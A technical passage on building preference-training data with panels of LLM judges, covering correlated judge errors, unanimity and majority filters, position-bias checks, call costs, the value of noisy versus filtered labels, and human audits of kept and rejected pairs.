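| 5 | 0.5% | 9.0% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 9.7% | 52% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 10.6% | 47% |

Each additional referee disagrees with the panel on some pairs it had labeled correctly, but never on the pairs with a shared error. With seven or more referees, the filter discards more correct labels than necessary, and shared errors make up a larger fraction of the labels that remain.

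### The effective number of referees

A developer can measure this overlap with a formula that Kohli borrows from survey sampling. Write 1 when a referee is wrong on a pair and 0 when it is right. If two referees have error rates e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share w of the pairs, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (w − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

Now average the errors of k referees. If each referee's errors have variance v and the mean correlation between referees is φ̄, the variance of the average is (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ̄). With n independent referees it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of referees:

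n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

When φ̄ is zero, n equals k, and when φ̄ is one, n is 1 however many referees there are. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ̄ and cannot exceed it.

In the worked example, φ̄ is 0.20 before any shared errors because the referees all do worse on the same close pairs, so the three referees are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The shared errors raise φ̄ to 0.37 and lower the effective number to 1.7. The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise, which makes it a diagnostic for the panel. It does not give the accuracy of unanimous labels, which also depends on how the errors are spread across pairs.

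Kohli applied it to nine models from seven developers, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the reference answer was the majority of 100 human labels. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five would have been equivalent to 1.96. On the pairs of responses, which came from RewardBench, a benchmark with known answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

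All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority label was right on only 63.1% of the other items, but a filter that required it would discard more than two thirds of the data. Kohli's items overrepresent sentences on which people disagree, so some of the 9.1% may be defensible readings. But ambiguity does not fully explain the judges' shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators gave the same label.

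Combining the judges' votes more carefully helped little. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy, and tried Dawid–Skene, an older method for crowdsourced labels that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of agreement alone. Across four datasets, the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. On the main task, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority, 70.7% against 72.0%. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation between their errors from 0.391 to 0.456.

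### Why models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes in a much larger set of models. They took existing multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% on the smaller leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the larger one, where random choice would give 13%.

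Models from the same developer, models built on the same base and models of similar size had more errors in common. So did accurate models, even after the analysis accounted for developer and the other factors. This is a problem for panels of frontier models, because the referees a developer would most like to use are also the ones most likely to make the same mistakes. Outsiders also may not be able to tell that two models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

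Their measure does not carry over directly to pairs. Only one response in a pair can be the wrong choice, so two mistaken referees agree automatically unless one declares a tie. For pairs, the useful quantity is how often two referees are wrong together, which φ measures.

The overlap probably arises because developers train on much the same public text and then adjust their models with similar human feedback. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests both causes, along with similar architectures, after comparing forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. That range overstates the faults they share, because an outcome that nobody could foresee produces the same error in every reasonable forecast. It should not be compared with Kohli's figures for judges.

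### Humans re-judge unanimous and split pairs

The most direct test of the unanimity rule on training data comes from grammatical error correction. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) needed preference pairs for a reward model that scores corrections. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each chose the better of two corrections of the same sentence, with no ties allowed. The three agreed on 4,846 of 8,093 pairs (59.9%). Ryu and colleagues discarded the rest and randomly drew 2,400 training pairs from those 4,846.

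To check the filter, four human annotators reviewed 50 pairs on which the judges had been unanimous and 50 on which the judges had split two to one. For each pair, the annotators could choose one of the two corrections or mark the pair as difficult. A human consensus meant that at least three of the four agreed.

| | 50 unanimous pairs | 50 split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human consensus, same as the judges' label | 24 | 11 |
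| Human consensus, opposite to the judges' label | 7 | 8 |
| No human consensus | 19 | 31 |

Humans reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones (p = 0.027), so unanimity among the judges did pick out pairs with a clearer winner. Where humans reached a consensus, it matched the judges' label on 77.4% of unanimous pairs and 57.9% of split pairs. Only this second comparison measures label accuracy, and its evidence is much weaker because it rests on 31 unanimous and 19 split pairs. The 95% intervals, about 60% to 89% and about 36% to 77%, overlap widely.

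In the table, humans backed 24 of the 50 labels that passed the filter, rejected 7, and could not agree on a winner for the other 19. Any two annotators gave the same answer on only 49.7% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous. Many of these comparisons may therefore have no settled answer, but a reward model trained on them still learns that one correction is better.

The judges might share a bias toward polished rewriting, since GPT-4o wrote at least one of the corrections in 87% of the training pairs. Ryu and colleagues checked for this bias in pairs that compared a rewrite with a lighter edit. Humans preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of these pairs, compared with 66.7% for the judges. This is mildly reassuring, but there were only about a dozen such pairs.

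They also ran the three judges on pairs from SEEDA, a benchmark of corrections with human preferences:

| Labels from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 75.5% |
| Majority of the three | 79.0% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 83.1% |

The last row covers fewer pairs than the others, so it is not directly comparable with them. Requiring unanimity only selects which pairs to include. All three judges give the same label on each of those pairs, so Claude Haiku alone would also have scored 83.1% on them.

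The size of that selection follows from the table. A split pair contains two right verdicts if the majority is right and one if it is wrong. Given the averages, the judges must have agreed on about 80% of the pairs, and the majority must have been right on about 62% of the split ones. By the formula above, dropping the split pairs gains 0.2 × (0.831 − 0.625), or 4 points over the majority. Claude Haiku was right on about 70% of the split pairs, compared with the majority's 62%, so the two weaker judges overruled it wrongly more often than they corrected it.

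### Panels that add little

In several other tests, majority voting did not beat the best single judge by a useful margin. In Kohli's study, the panel of nine scored 72.0% on the main task and its best member scored 71.8%. On RewardBench, the best member scored 95.5% and the panel 92.7%. A developer needs labeled data to know which judge is best, so the comparison slightly favors the single judge. It still shows how much accuracy a panel can lose when weaker judges outvote a strong one.

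*LLMAdBench* shows a larger contrast. Its eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted which of two placements of an advertisement human readers would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. The benchmark had two versions, only one of which marked the advertisement as sponsored.

| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge of the eight | 48.1% | 50.3% |
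| Majority of eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on human preferences | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, did worse than all eight judges before its training. Its advantage afterwards came from human labels for this task, which contained information that the eight larger models together could not supply. Because the labels were specific to this task, the result is not evidence against panels in general.

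Part of the judges' shortfall was a recognizable error that they shared. When the advertisement was unmarked, human readers most often preferred it late in the answer but before the end, while seven of the eight judges most often preferred it after the answer. If a developer had kept only the labels on which these judges all agreed, many of those labels would have taught the new judge to prefer advertisements at the end.

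Referees can also be near copies of each other. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four OpenAI models read the records of 57 coding-agent runs, 47 of them failures, and marked the step where each run first went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, while GPT-5.5 and o3 matched on 21. When one of the GPT-6 models was compared with both GPT-5.5 and o3, all three agreed on only 3 runs.

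The four judges fell into two groups. The two GPT-6 models reported a mistake in almost every failed run, but also in 8 of the 10 successful ones. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in only 4 of the successful runs and o3 in only 3, but they reported none in about a quarter of the failed runs. A vote among all four would in effect count the GPT-6 models' shared opinion twice.

Shen and colleagues also tested the labels without relying on anyone's opinion. They restarted the agent many times from before and after each marked step and measured whether its chance of success had fallen. For each of the two GPT-6 models, 30 of 46 labels pointed to a step where it had not fallen at all, so the two models' 91% agreement with each other was not evidence of accuracy. Locating a step in a long record is much harder than choosing between two responses, so the low agreement among the other judges does not show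 what to expect when judges compare pairs, but duplicated votes are a risk in both tasks.

Very low agreement is a different problem. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) evaluates a patch that restores safe behavior in fine-tuned models. Three judges, with 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters, labeled 275,966 responses, mostly by choosing between two labels such as refusal and compliance. They were unanimous on 22.4% of responses, below the 25% expected from three judges flipping coins between two labels. The largest and smallest judges agreed on only 36.2%, which suggests that they applied the instructions in systematically different ways, or that the smallest could not apply them reliably.

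Han and Takahashi use the majority label, and their figures show why keeping only unanimous labels would have been risky. They had another model label a sample of the responses. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it matched the majority label on 90.5% of the responses where the judges were unanimous and 71.1% of the others. On a cybersecurity benchmark, it matched on 39.3% of the unanimous responses and 53.0% of the others, although the 39.3% is based on only 28 responses. Because the additional judge is also a model, these figures measure how often it agrees with the majority, not whether the labels are correct.

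Restricting the analysis to unanimous responses also reversed the patch's measured effect on cyber misuse for two model families. For models built on Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of 3.9 points became a loss of 4.2, and for models built on Qwen3.5-27B, a gain of 3.1 points became a loss of 2.1. For these two families, both analyses used the same models and recorded verdicts, so the reversals came from keeping only the unanimous responses.

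### Choosing the referees

A referee's competence matters more than the independence of its errors. In the worked example, requiring two referees to agree keeps 79% of pairs, with an error rate of 6.3% among those kept. Adding a third referee of the same quality lowers the error rate to 2.8% and retention to 68%. If the third referee guesses at random instead, the error rate stays at 6.3% and retention halves to 39%. When all referees must agree, a weak referee removes good labels along with bad ones, even if its errors look independent.

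Referees of similar strength usually agree far more than Han and Takahashi's did. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 decide whether answers about office documents contained specific facts. Any two of the three reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of these decisions. Most of the disagreement involved Gemini, which was stricter than the others. A difference in strictness matters less when referees compare pairs than when they make yes-or-no judgments like these, because a strict referee is strict with both responses, although it can still affect how often the referee declares a tie.

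The referees should come from different developers, and two versions of one model should not count as two votes. This precaution is easy to take, but its benefit is limited. In Kohli's main task, the errors of models from the same developer correlated only 0.047 more than those of models from different developers, and on RewardBench the difference was 0.109. The three most correlated pairs of judges were all from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

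It also helps to use referees unrelated to the models that wrote the responses. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading answers gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. If all the referees are related to the models they grade, they will share this bias.

Since names are a poor guide, the developer has to measure the overlap. A few hundred pairs with human labels are enough for a first estimate. The developer runs every candidate on this sample and computes each one's error rate and the correlation φ between every two candidates. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized at about 200 items, and the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Three referees with a correlation of 0.16 would be equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, slightly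 more than all nine judges in that study.

The developer can then test whole panels on the same verdicts without further calls. Six candidates form 20 groups of three, and the developer can measure the retention and the error rate of the unanimous labels for each group. With 200 pairs, a group may have only ten or twenty wrong unanimous labels, so a difference of two or three points between groups means little. When groups are that close, choosing the one with accurate members and low correlations is safer than choosing the one with the fewest errors in the sample.

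## Combining the checks: accuracy gained, examples and calls spent

Running every check takes three judges, each voting five times in each of two presentation orders. That is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 calls per pair, or 300,000 calls for 10,000 pairs. Few projects need all of these calls, because the checks overlap, many pairs fail within the first few calls, and a very strict filter can leave a training set that is less useful than the unfiltered one.

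### Why retention rates do not multiply

In the previous section's example of 10,000 pairs, each referee is right 95% of the time on the 7,000 clear pairs and 60% of the time on the 3,000 close ones. For simplicity, we assume that order has no effect, so a verdict in the swapped order is another independent vote. One referee's swap check then keeps 79% of pairs, and a unanimous vote of three referees, voting once each, keeps 68%.

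The combined filter has all three referees judge each pair in both orders and keeps the pair only if all six verdicts pick the same response. Multiplying the separate rates (0.79 for each referee's swap check and 0.68 for unanimity) predicts that the filter would keep 34% of pairs, but it actually keeps 53%.

Twelve of the 19 points between them arise because the checks tend to reject the same close pairs. After one swap check, clear pairs make up 80% of the pool instead of 70%, so the next referee's swap check keeps 83% of the pairs it receives instead of 79%. The other 7 arise because verdicts that pass a swap check are mostly right, and right verdicts agree with each other.

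| Rule | Calls | Pairs kept | Label error rate | Calls per kept label | Close pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15.5% | 1.0 | 3,000 |
| One referee, both orders | 20,000 | 7,895 | 6.3% | 2.5 | 1,560 |
| Three referees, one order | 30,000 | 6,843 | 2.8% | 4.4 | 840 |
| Three referees, both orders | 60,000 | 5,298 | 0.2% | 11.3 | 152 |
| Three referees, both orders, four of five votes in each | 300,000 | 6,108 | under 0.1% | 49.1 | 4 |

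The 30-call design keeps more pairs than the six-call design because one stray vote no longer removes a clear pair. It also removes all but 4 of the 3,000 close pairs. Its error rate is unrealistically low, since real judges repeat many of their mistakes from vote to vote.

The overlap is smaller when pairs fail for reasons other than closeness in quality. Several works assume closeness is the main cause. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), for example, simulates annotators who err more often when the margin is small. But Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, found only a weak link between closeness and failure for a small vision model that picked the best of several images. The model's choice changed with the order of the images on 63% of prompts in the third where the images were closest in quality, and on 54% in the third where they were furthest apart. A developer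 should therefore run all the checks together on a few hundred pairs and measure the share kept.

Overlap also limits what each further check adds. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) built pairs of customer-service conversations by instructing an agent to behave well, acceptably or badly, so every pair came with a label. Two small judges then checked the pairs in sequence, each rejecting any pair whose label it disagreed with. On 150 pairs that human annotators also labeled, the first judge raised label accuracy from 73.3% to 84.2% and kept 114 pairs. The second judge rejected 10 more, but 8 of those had the right label, and accuracy rose only to 84.6%.

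Repeated votes have the same diminishing returns. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), three calls to a judge gave about 70% of the improvement from eight. Other ways of reducing random variation added little on top of many votes, because they removed the same noise. The spread of a judge's scores across calls also predicted its mistakes only weakly. Wrong judgments had a wider spread than right ones only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

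### Cheap rejections first

When a pair must pass every check, the order of the checks does not affect which pairs survive, but it does affect the bill. Suppose check A costs c_A per pair and rejects a share r_A, and check B costs c_B and rejects r_B. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − r_A)c_B per pair, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − r_B)c_A. A should go first when

c_A / r_A < c_B / r_B

that is, when it costs less per rejection. With three or more checks, the developer has to measure the later rejection rates on the pairs that are still in the pool.

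For example, a small referee might cost 1 unit per call and a large one 10, with each checking every pair it receives in both orders. If the small referee rejects 40% of pairs and the large one 15%, filtering 10,000 pairs costs 140,000 units with the small referee first and 217,000 with the large one first. This is a reason to run a cheap check early, provided it is good enough to include at all.

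A sensible sequence starts with tests that need no judge, such as running the code or comparing a final number with a known answer. The cheapest competent judge then compares each pair in both orders. Other judges see only the pairs that pass these checks, and repeated votes come last, if at all.

Within each stage, the developer can stop as soon as the outcome is certain. Under a unanimous rule, one contrary verdict is enough to reject a pair. In the worked example, stopping there cuts the six-call design from 60,000 calls to about 46,600 without changing any labels. In the 30-call design, where a response needs four votes in each set of five, a set is decided once the response has won four votes or lost two. Stopping then cuts 300,000 calls to about 185,500. A close pair takes 6.7 calls on average and a clear pair 23.6, so most of the calls go to confirming the labels of clear pairs.

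Cost per kept label is the figure to compare across designs. If preparing a pair costs g, judging it costs c and the filter keeps a share R, each kept label costs (g + c)/R. The sum includes preparation because the developer also pays for the prompts and responses in rejected pairs. Chang and colleagues spent $23.63 on 1,000 kept pairs, or about 2.4 cents each, using only small open models.

Their retries also show that each kept pair takes more attempts as the easy tasks run out. When the judges rejected a pair, the pipeline generated new conversations for the same task, up to two more times. The filter kept 68% of pairs on the first attempt, 45% on the second and 36% on the third, so each kept pair took about 1.5 attempts in the first round and 2.4 in the retries. A developer with plenty of fresh prompts would do better to use those than to retry rejected tasks.

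With some labeled pairs, a developer can also test whether another judge is worth calling. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) add a judge only if it measurably improves predictions of the human label, given the judges already on the panel. Some judges are added for every item, and others only for the types of items where they help. On LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following comparisons, this policy used an average of 3.5 of the seven judges and was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the plain panel of seven. On a set of human votes between chatbots, it stopped after one judge with no loss of accuracy.

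A larger panel is sometimes better than a small one. On RewardBench, Zhu and colleagues got the lowest prediction error by calling all seven judges and learning how to combine their outputs. This method uses more information than a count of agreeing votes, but it needs labeled data.

### Calling again only when verdicts conflict

When a judge's verdicts on a pair conflict, adaptive repetition calls the judge again instead of dropping the pair. In the version from *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees the pair once in each order per round. The rounds repeat until one response has more votes and wins, up to a limit of 12 rounds, or 24 calls.

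The method relies on the fact that position bias tends to make a judge's votes unstable in only one of the two orders. Suppose a judge prefers response A but also favors whichever response comes first. It picks A every time when A comes first, but its votes may vary when A comes second, because the two tendencies conflict. After two rounds, it might have picked A twice in the first order and B twice in the second, a tie. If it then picks A in both orders in the third round, A leads by four votes to two. The votes have changed only in the order that produced B, so A will probably keep its lead.

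Vardasbi and colleagues tested this on three unnamed models and five datasets. Both orders gave mixed votes on only 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, so the assumption that at least one order is stable nearly always held. Early stopping matched the accuracy of the 24-call majority:

| Average calls per pair | Preference data | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed repetition | 24 | 24 |
| Early stopping | 3.3–9.4 | 3.1–4.8 |
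| Early stopping with a confidence estimate | 2.6–4.7 | 2.4–2.9 |
| One call in each order | 2 | 2 |

Early stopping saved an average of 81% of judge calls. The saving rose to 87%, and accuracy fell slightly, when the judge also stated its confidence and a simple model used this to predict which deadlocks were not worth pursuing. The 87% may be too high, because the predictor needs a calibration sample of 10% of the pairs, each judged 24 times. Even if the remaining pairs took only two calls each, the average would be 4.2 calls per pair, higher than five of the six reported averages.

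Both savings also look large because they are measured against a 24-call baseline. Adaptive repetition uses more calls than the swap check, but it labels pairs that the swap check would drop. If 40% of pairs conflict at first and the average is 3.6 calls per pair, each conflicting pair takes four further calls on average. That is reasonable when pairs are scarce, but the pairs that take many rounds to settle are mostly close in quality or strongly affected by order. A filter can stop after two or three rounds and drop the pairs that are still tied.

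*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) applies the same idea to a panel. Two open models, given a reference answer, marked answers to factual questions as true or false, and a third model broke the tie when they disagreed. Across 16 combinations of dataset and answering model, the panel's verdicts agreed with the human majority more closely than any single judge's did.

The third vote cannot change the outcome when the first two agree, so DAFE can skip it and still give the same labels as a full three-judge majority. The gain in accuracy comes from majority voting, and DAFE only saves calls. If the first two judges disagree on a share d of items, the average is 2 + d calls per item instead of 3, which saves at most a third. In the office-document benchmark by Shaik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed on 22.0% of decisions. Calling GPT-5.4 only for those would take 2.22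 calls on average, a saving of 26%. The saving in money would be larger if the third judge were more expensive than the others, reaching 65% if it cost ten times as much per call.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more expensive version, in which GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge every case and GPT-6 Astra settles any disagreement.

A unanimity filter should call the third referee only when the first two agree, the opposite of DAFE's rule, because a pair fails as soon as two referees disagree. In the worked example, DAFE takes 2.21 calls per pair and keeps every pair, with an error rate of 11.1%. Unanimity takes 2.79 calls per pair and keeps 68% of pairs, with an error rate of 2.8%. DAFE is the better fit when every pair needs a label, and unanimity when some pairs can be discarded.

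### When a smaller, cleaner set is worth more

To compare training sets of different sizes and error rates, a developer needs a common unit. If errors reverse each label at random with probability e, then n labels are worth roughly

n(1 − 2e)²

clean ones. The rule follows from a theorem by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates and proves. Suppose a trained judge's true error rate is R. It disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

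e + (1 − 2e)R

A perfect judge disagrees with the labels at rate e, because it disagrees only where a label is wrong. With e = 0.25, a judge that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees at a rate of 0.30. Label noise has cut the gap between the two judges from 10 points to 5, so detecting it takes about four times as many examples. This is why, in the theorem, the number of examples that suffices to find a good judge grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

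Preference training follows a similar rule. According to *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), random flips at rate e multiply the error bound of a noise-corrected form of DPO by 1/(1 − 2e). Since that bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, making up for the flips again takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

Here is the rule applied to one pool of 10,000 pairs under two filters:

| Training set | Labels | Error rate | (1 − 2e)² | Worth in clean labels |
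|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 10,000 | 25% | 0.2500 | 2,500 |
| Moderate filter | 4,500 | 8% | 0.7056 | 3,175 |
| Strict filter | 2,000 | 4% | 0.8464 | 1,693 |

The moderate filter wins. The strict one halves the error rate again, but its set is worth less than the unfiltered labels. In general, a filter that lowers the error rate from e₀ to e₁ pays only if its retention exceeds

((1 − 2e₀)/(1 − 2e₁))²

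The moderate filter passes this test because it keeps 45% of pairs and needs to keep only 35%. The strict filter fails, since it keeps 20% and would need 30%. The test is harder to pass when the judge is more accurate. If single verdicts are already right 90% of the time, even a filter that removed every error would have to keep 64% of the pairs.

In the PADMÉ data, the 150 unfiltered pairs are worth 33 clean labels by this rule, the 114 that passed the first judge are worth 53, and the 104 that passed both are worth 50. The second judge cost money and slightly reduced the value of the set, but it rejected only ten pairs, so the difference could easily be chance.

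The squared rule is only rough. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proves a general limit under which n noisy labels can be worth at most n(1 − 2e) clean ones, without the square. If a training method came close to that limit, the three sets in the table would be worth 5,000, 3,780 and 1,840 clean labels, and not filtering would be best. A small advantage under the squared rule is therefore a weak reason to filter.

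The comparison also assumes a fixed pool. If new pairs are almost free, labeling more of them once can be better than checking each one. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares labeling many items once, with noise, to labeling fewer items with enough votes to make every label right. When errors are independent, the second approach takes slightly more labels in total. Van Rooyen and Williamson suggest choosing between sources by multiplying the price of a label by its noise penalty, which here is 1/(1 − 2e)².

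In the five-rule example, that comes to 2.1 judge calls per clean-equivalent label for single verdicts and 3.3 for the swap check, so single verdicts are cheaper if pairs cost nothing. The swap check becomes cheaper once preparing a pair costs more than about 2.8 judge calls. Generating long responses with a large model can easily cost that much, and training on the extra noisy examples adds to the cost of single verdicts.

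Requiring more agreement can also hurt when verdicts are used to rank outputs. In *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Braun and Forell (2026) had five models compare summaries of researchers' expertise and treated a comparison as a draw if too few verdicts agreed. The resulting rankings correlated with the researchers' own at 0.65 when all verdicts had to agree, 0.77 when three quarters had to, and 0.83 under a simple majority. The study was small and none of these correlations was statistically significant, but the direction fits the arithmetic.

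### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that label errors are random. Random errors raise every candidate judge's disagreement with the labels without changing the judges' ranking, so the best judge still fits the labels best. Systematic errors can change the ranking. If 8% of the labels are wrong because the referees favor long answers, a new judge with the same bias can fit every label, while a perfect judge disagrees with 8% of them. The formula would still count 4,500 such labels as equivalent to 3,175 clean ones.

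Learning can work even when errors are more likely on some pairs than on others. Diochnos also covers Massart noise, in which the chance of a wrong label varies between examples but always stays below one half. Close pairs fit this description if the referee does better than a coin flip on them. Shared errors do not fit it, and because they survive filtering, the formula overvalues strictly filtered sets the most.

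Corrections for noise become less effective for the same reason. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to doubtful comparisons during training. In its simulations, this reduced the relative error of plain DPO by 0.25 when label flips were random, but by only 0.14 when they depended on features of the responses.

The formula also assumes that the trained judge will meet pairs like those in its training set. Filters remove close pairs first, and the total hides the loss. Applying the formula to the close pairs alone in the five-rule example gives a different picture:

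| Rule | Worth in clean labels, all pairs | Worth in clean labels, close pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 4,761 | 120 |
| One referee, both orders | 6,030 | 231 |
| Three referees, one order | 6,093 | 248 |
| Three referees, both orders | 5,249 | 107 |
| Three referees, both orders, four of five votes in each | 6,108 | 4 |

The 30-call design does slightly better over all pairs, but it leaves almost no close pairs to train on. Using three judges and showing each pair in only one order does nearly as well overall and far better on close pairs, with a tenth of the calls.

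### A measured case: choosing images

Seo's audit measured what a strict filter gains and loses. The judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, had to choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts about situations in ten countries. Human annotators had already rated how well each image matched its prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing at random would have scored 0.730 on average, and always choosing the highest-rated image would have scored 0.929. The judge saw each set of images in three orders, and a unanimity filter kept a prompt only if it picked the same image every time.

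| Rule | Prompts kept | Gain over random choice on those prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One order, no filter | 100% | 0.039 |
| Majority of three orders, no filter | 100% | 0.065 |
| At least two of three orders agree | 80.7% | 0.094 |
| All three orders agree | 40.3% | 0.141 |

On the 179 prompts that unanimity rejected, the judge's choice in the original order was 0.030 worse than a random choice, so the filter had kept most of the judge's useful decisions. If every rejected prompt got a random image, the two-of-three rule would still have the larger average gain over all 300 prompts, at 0.076 compared with 0.057 under unanimity. Both rules need three calls per prompt, which took about three times as long as one.

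Seo also tried a fourth order, but only on the 200 prompts that had four images. Requiring all four orders to agree kept 27.5% of these, with a gain of 0.127. The three-order figure of 40.3% includes another 100 prompts with three images, so the difference between the two runs does not measure the effect of the fourth order alone.

Filtering Qwen's labels by agreement with a second model was harmful. Qwen and the weaker SmolVLM2 picked the same image on 59 prompts, and Qwen's choices on those prompts were worse than random by 0.060. Both models favored the images shown first, so they often agreed because of position.

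The value of the order check depended on the judge. Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger model from the same family, had almost no overall preference for the first position, but its choice changed with the order on 43% of prompts. On those prompts its original choice beat random by 0.068, so the order check would have removed mostly good decisions, whereas it had removed mostly bad ones from the smaller model.

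## Auditing the filter and dealing with rejected pairs

To find out whether a filter removes bad labels or good ones, a developer needs human labels for samples of both the kept and the rejected pairs. The retention rate does not show the difference, and Seo's audit of image judges needed human ratings to detect it.

### Drawing and labeling the samples

The audit takes five steps:

1. Draw 200 kept pairs and 200 rejected pairs at random. For each rejected pair, note the label it would have had without the filter, such as the referee's first verdict.
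2. Mix the two samples, shuffle the order of the responses, and hide the verdicts, the referees' reasons and the names of the models.
3. Have three annotators label every pair independently.
4. Count a label as wrong if most annotators chose the other response. Count ties and pairs without a majority separately.
5. Compare the two samples by error rate, topic, difficulty and response length.

Ryu and colleagues did something similar for grammar corrections, but 50 pairs per group were too few to compare error rates reliably.

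Annotators need the option not to pick a winner. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has four answers: A, B, tie, and "both bad / cannot judge". A forced choice would make pairs without a winner look like labeling errors.

The annotators should not see the verdicts, because people tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own limits, one author labeled 420 items with the automated labels hidden, then compared the two sets. They differed on 42 items, but the author attributed only one of these to a genuine labeling error. The others were ambiguous items or cases where software had misread a response. Disagreements in a filter audit are worth sorting the same way, since a parsing bug calls for a code fix rather than a stricter filter.

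Developers who also want a closer look at suspicious pairs can check extra ones and leave them out of the error estimate. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) did this with 25 low-confidence records that it added to a random sample of 293. The alternative is to include the extra pairs and weight each group by its size. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), reviewers checked 90 of 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of model labeling had agreed, and deliberately drew more from the categories the models had flagged as faulty. They found two errors, or 2.2% of the sample. Both came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had checked 25, so the weighted estimate is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%. The paper does not treat that figure as an upper limit, because groups with no observed errors may still contain some.

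Software that looks for label errors cannot replace the annotators. As *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) explains for a set of 400,000 labeled documents, these tools compare each label with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. When a mistake is frequent and systematic, the model learns it and predicts the same wrong label with high confidence, so the tools miss it. Errors that several judges share are of this kind.

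### How much 200 pairs can tell

Suppose an audit of 200 kept labels finds that 16 are wrong. The estimated label error rate is 8%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 12.7%. If the true rate were 4.6%, the chance of finding 16 or more errors would be 2.5%, and if it were 12.7%, the chance of finding 16 or fewer would also be 2.5%. In a kept set of 6,000 pairs, the interval corresponds to about 280 to 760 wrong labels.

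A margin of two points either way would take about 700 pairs if the developer fixes the number in advance. Checking the interval after every label and stopping once it is narrow enough takes more pairs. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid under this kind of stopping. On a set of image labels with an error rate of 8.09%, it typically needed about 1,400 to 1,540 checks for the same margin.

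The rejected sample gives the other half of the picture. Suppose that the filter kept 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, and that annotators found a winner in every audited pair:

| | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the pool | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong labels among 200 audited | 16 (8%) | 64 (32%) |
| 95% interval | 4.6–12.7% | 26–39% |
| Estimated wrong labels in the pool | 480 | 1,280 |
| Estimated right labels in the pool | 5,520 | 2,720 |

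The rejected labels are four times as likely to be wrong as the kept ones, but the filter also discarded 2,720 correct labels. By the (1 − 2e)² rule from the previous section, the kept pairs are worth 4,234 clean labels and the unfiltered pool is worth 4,199, so filtering made little difference.

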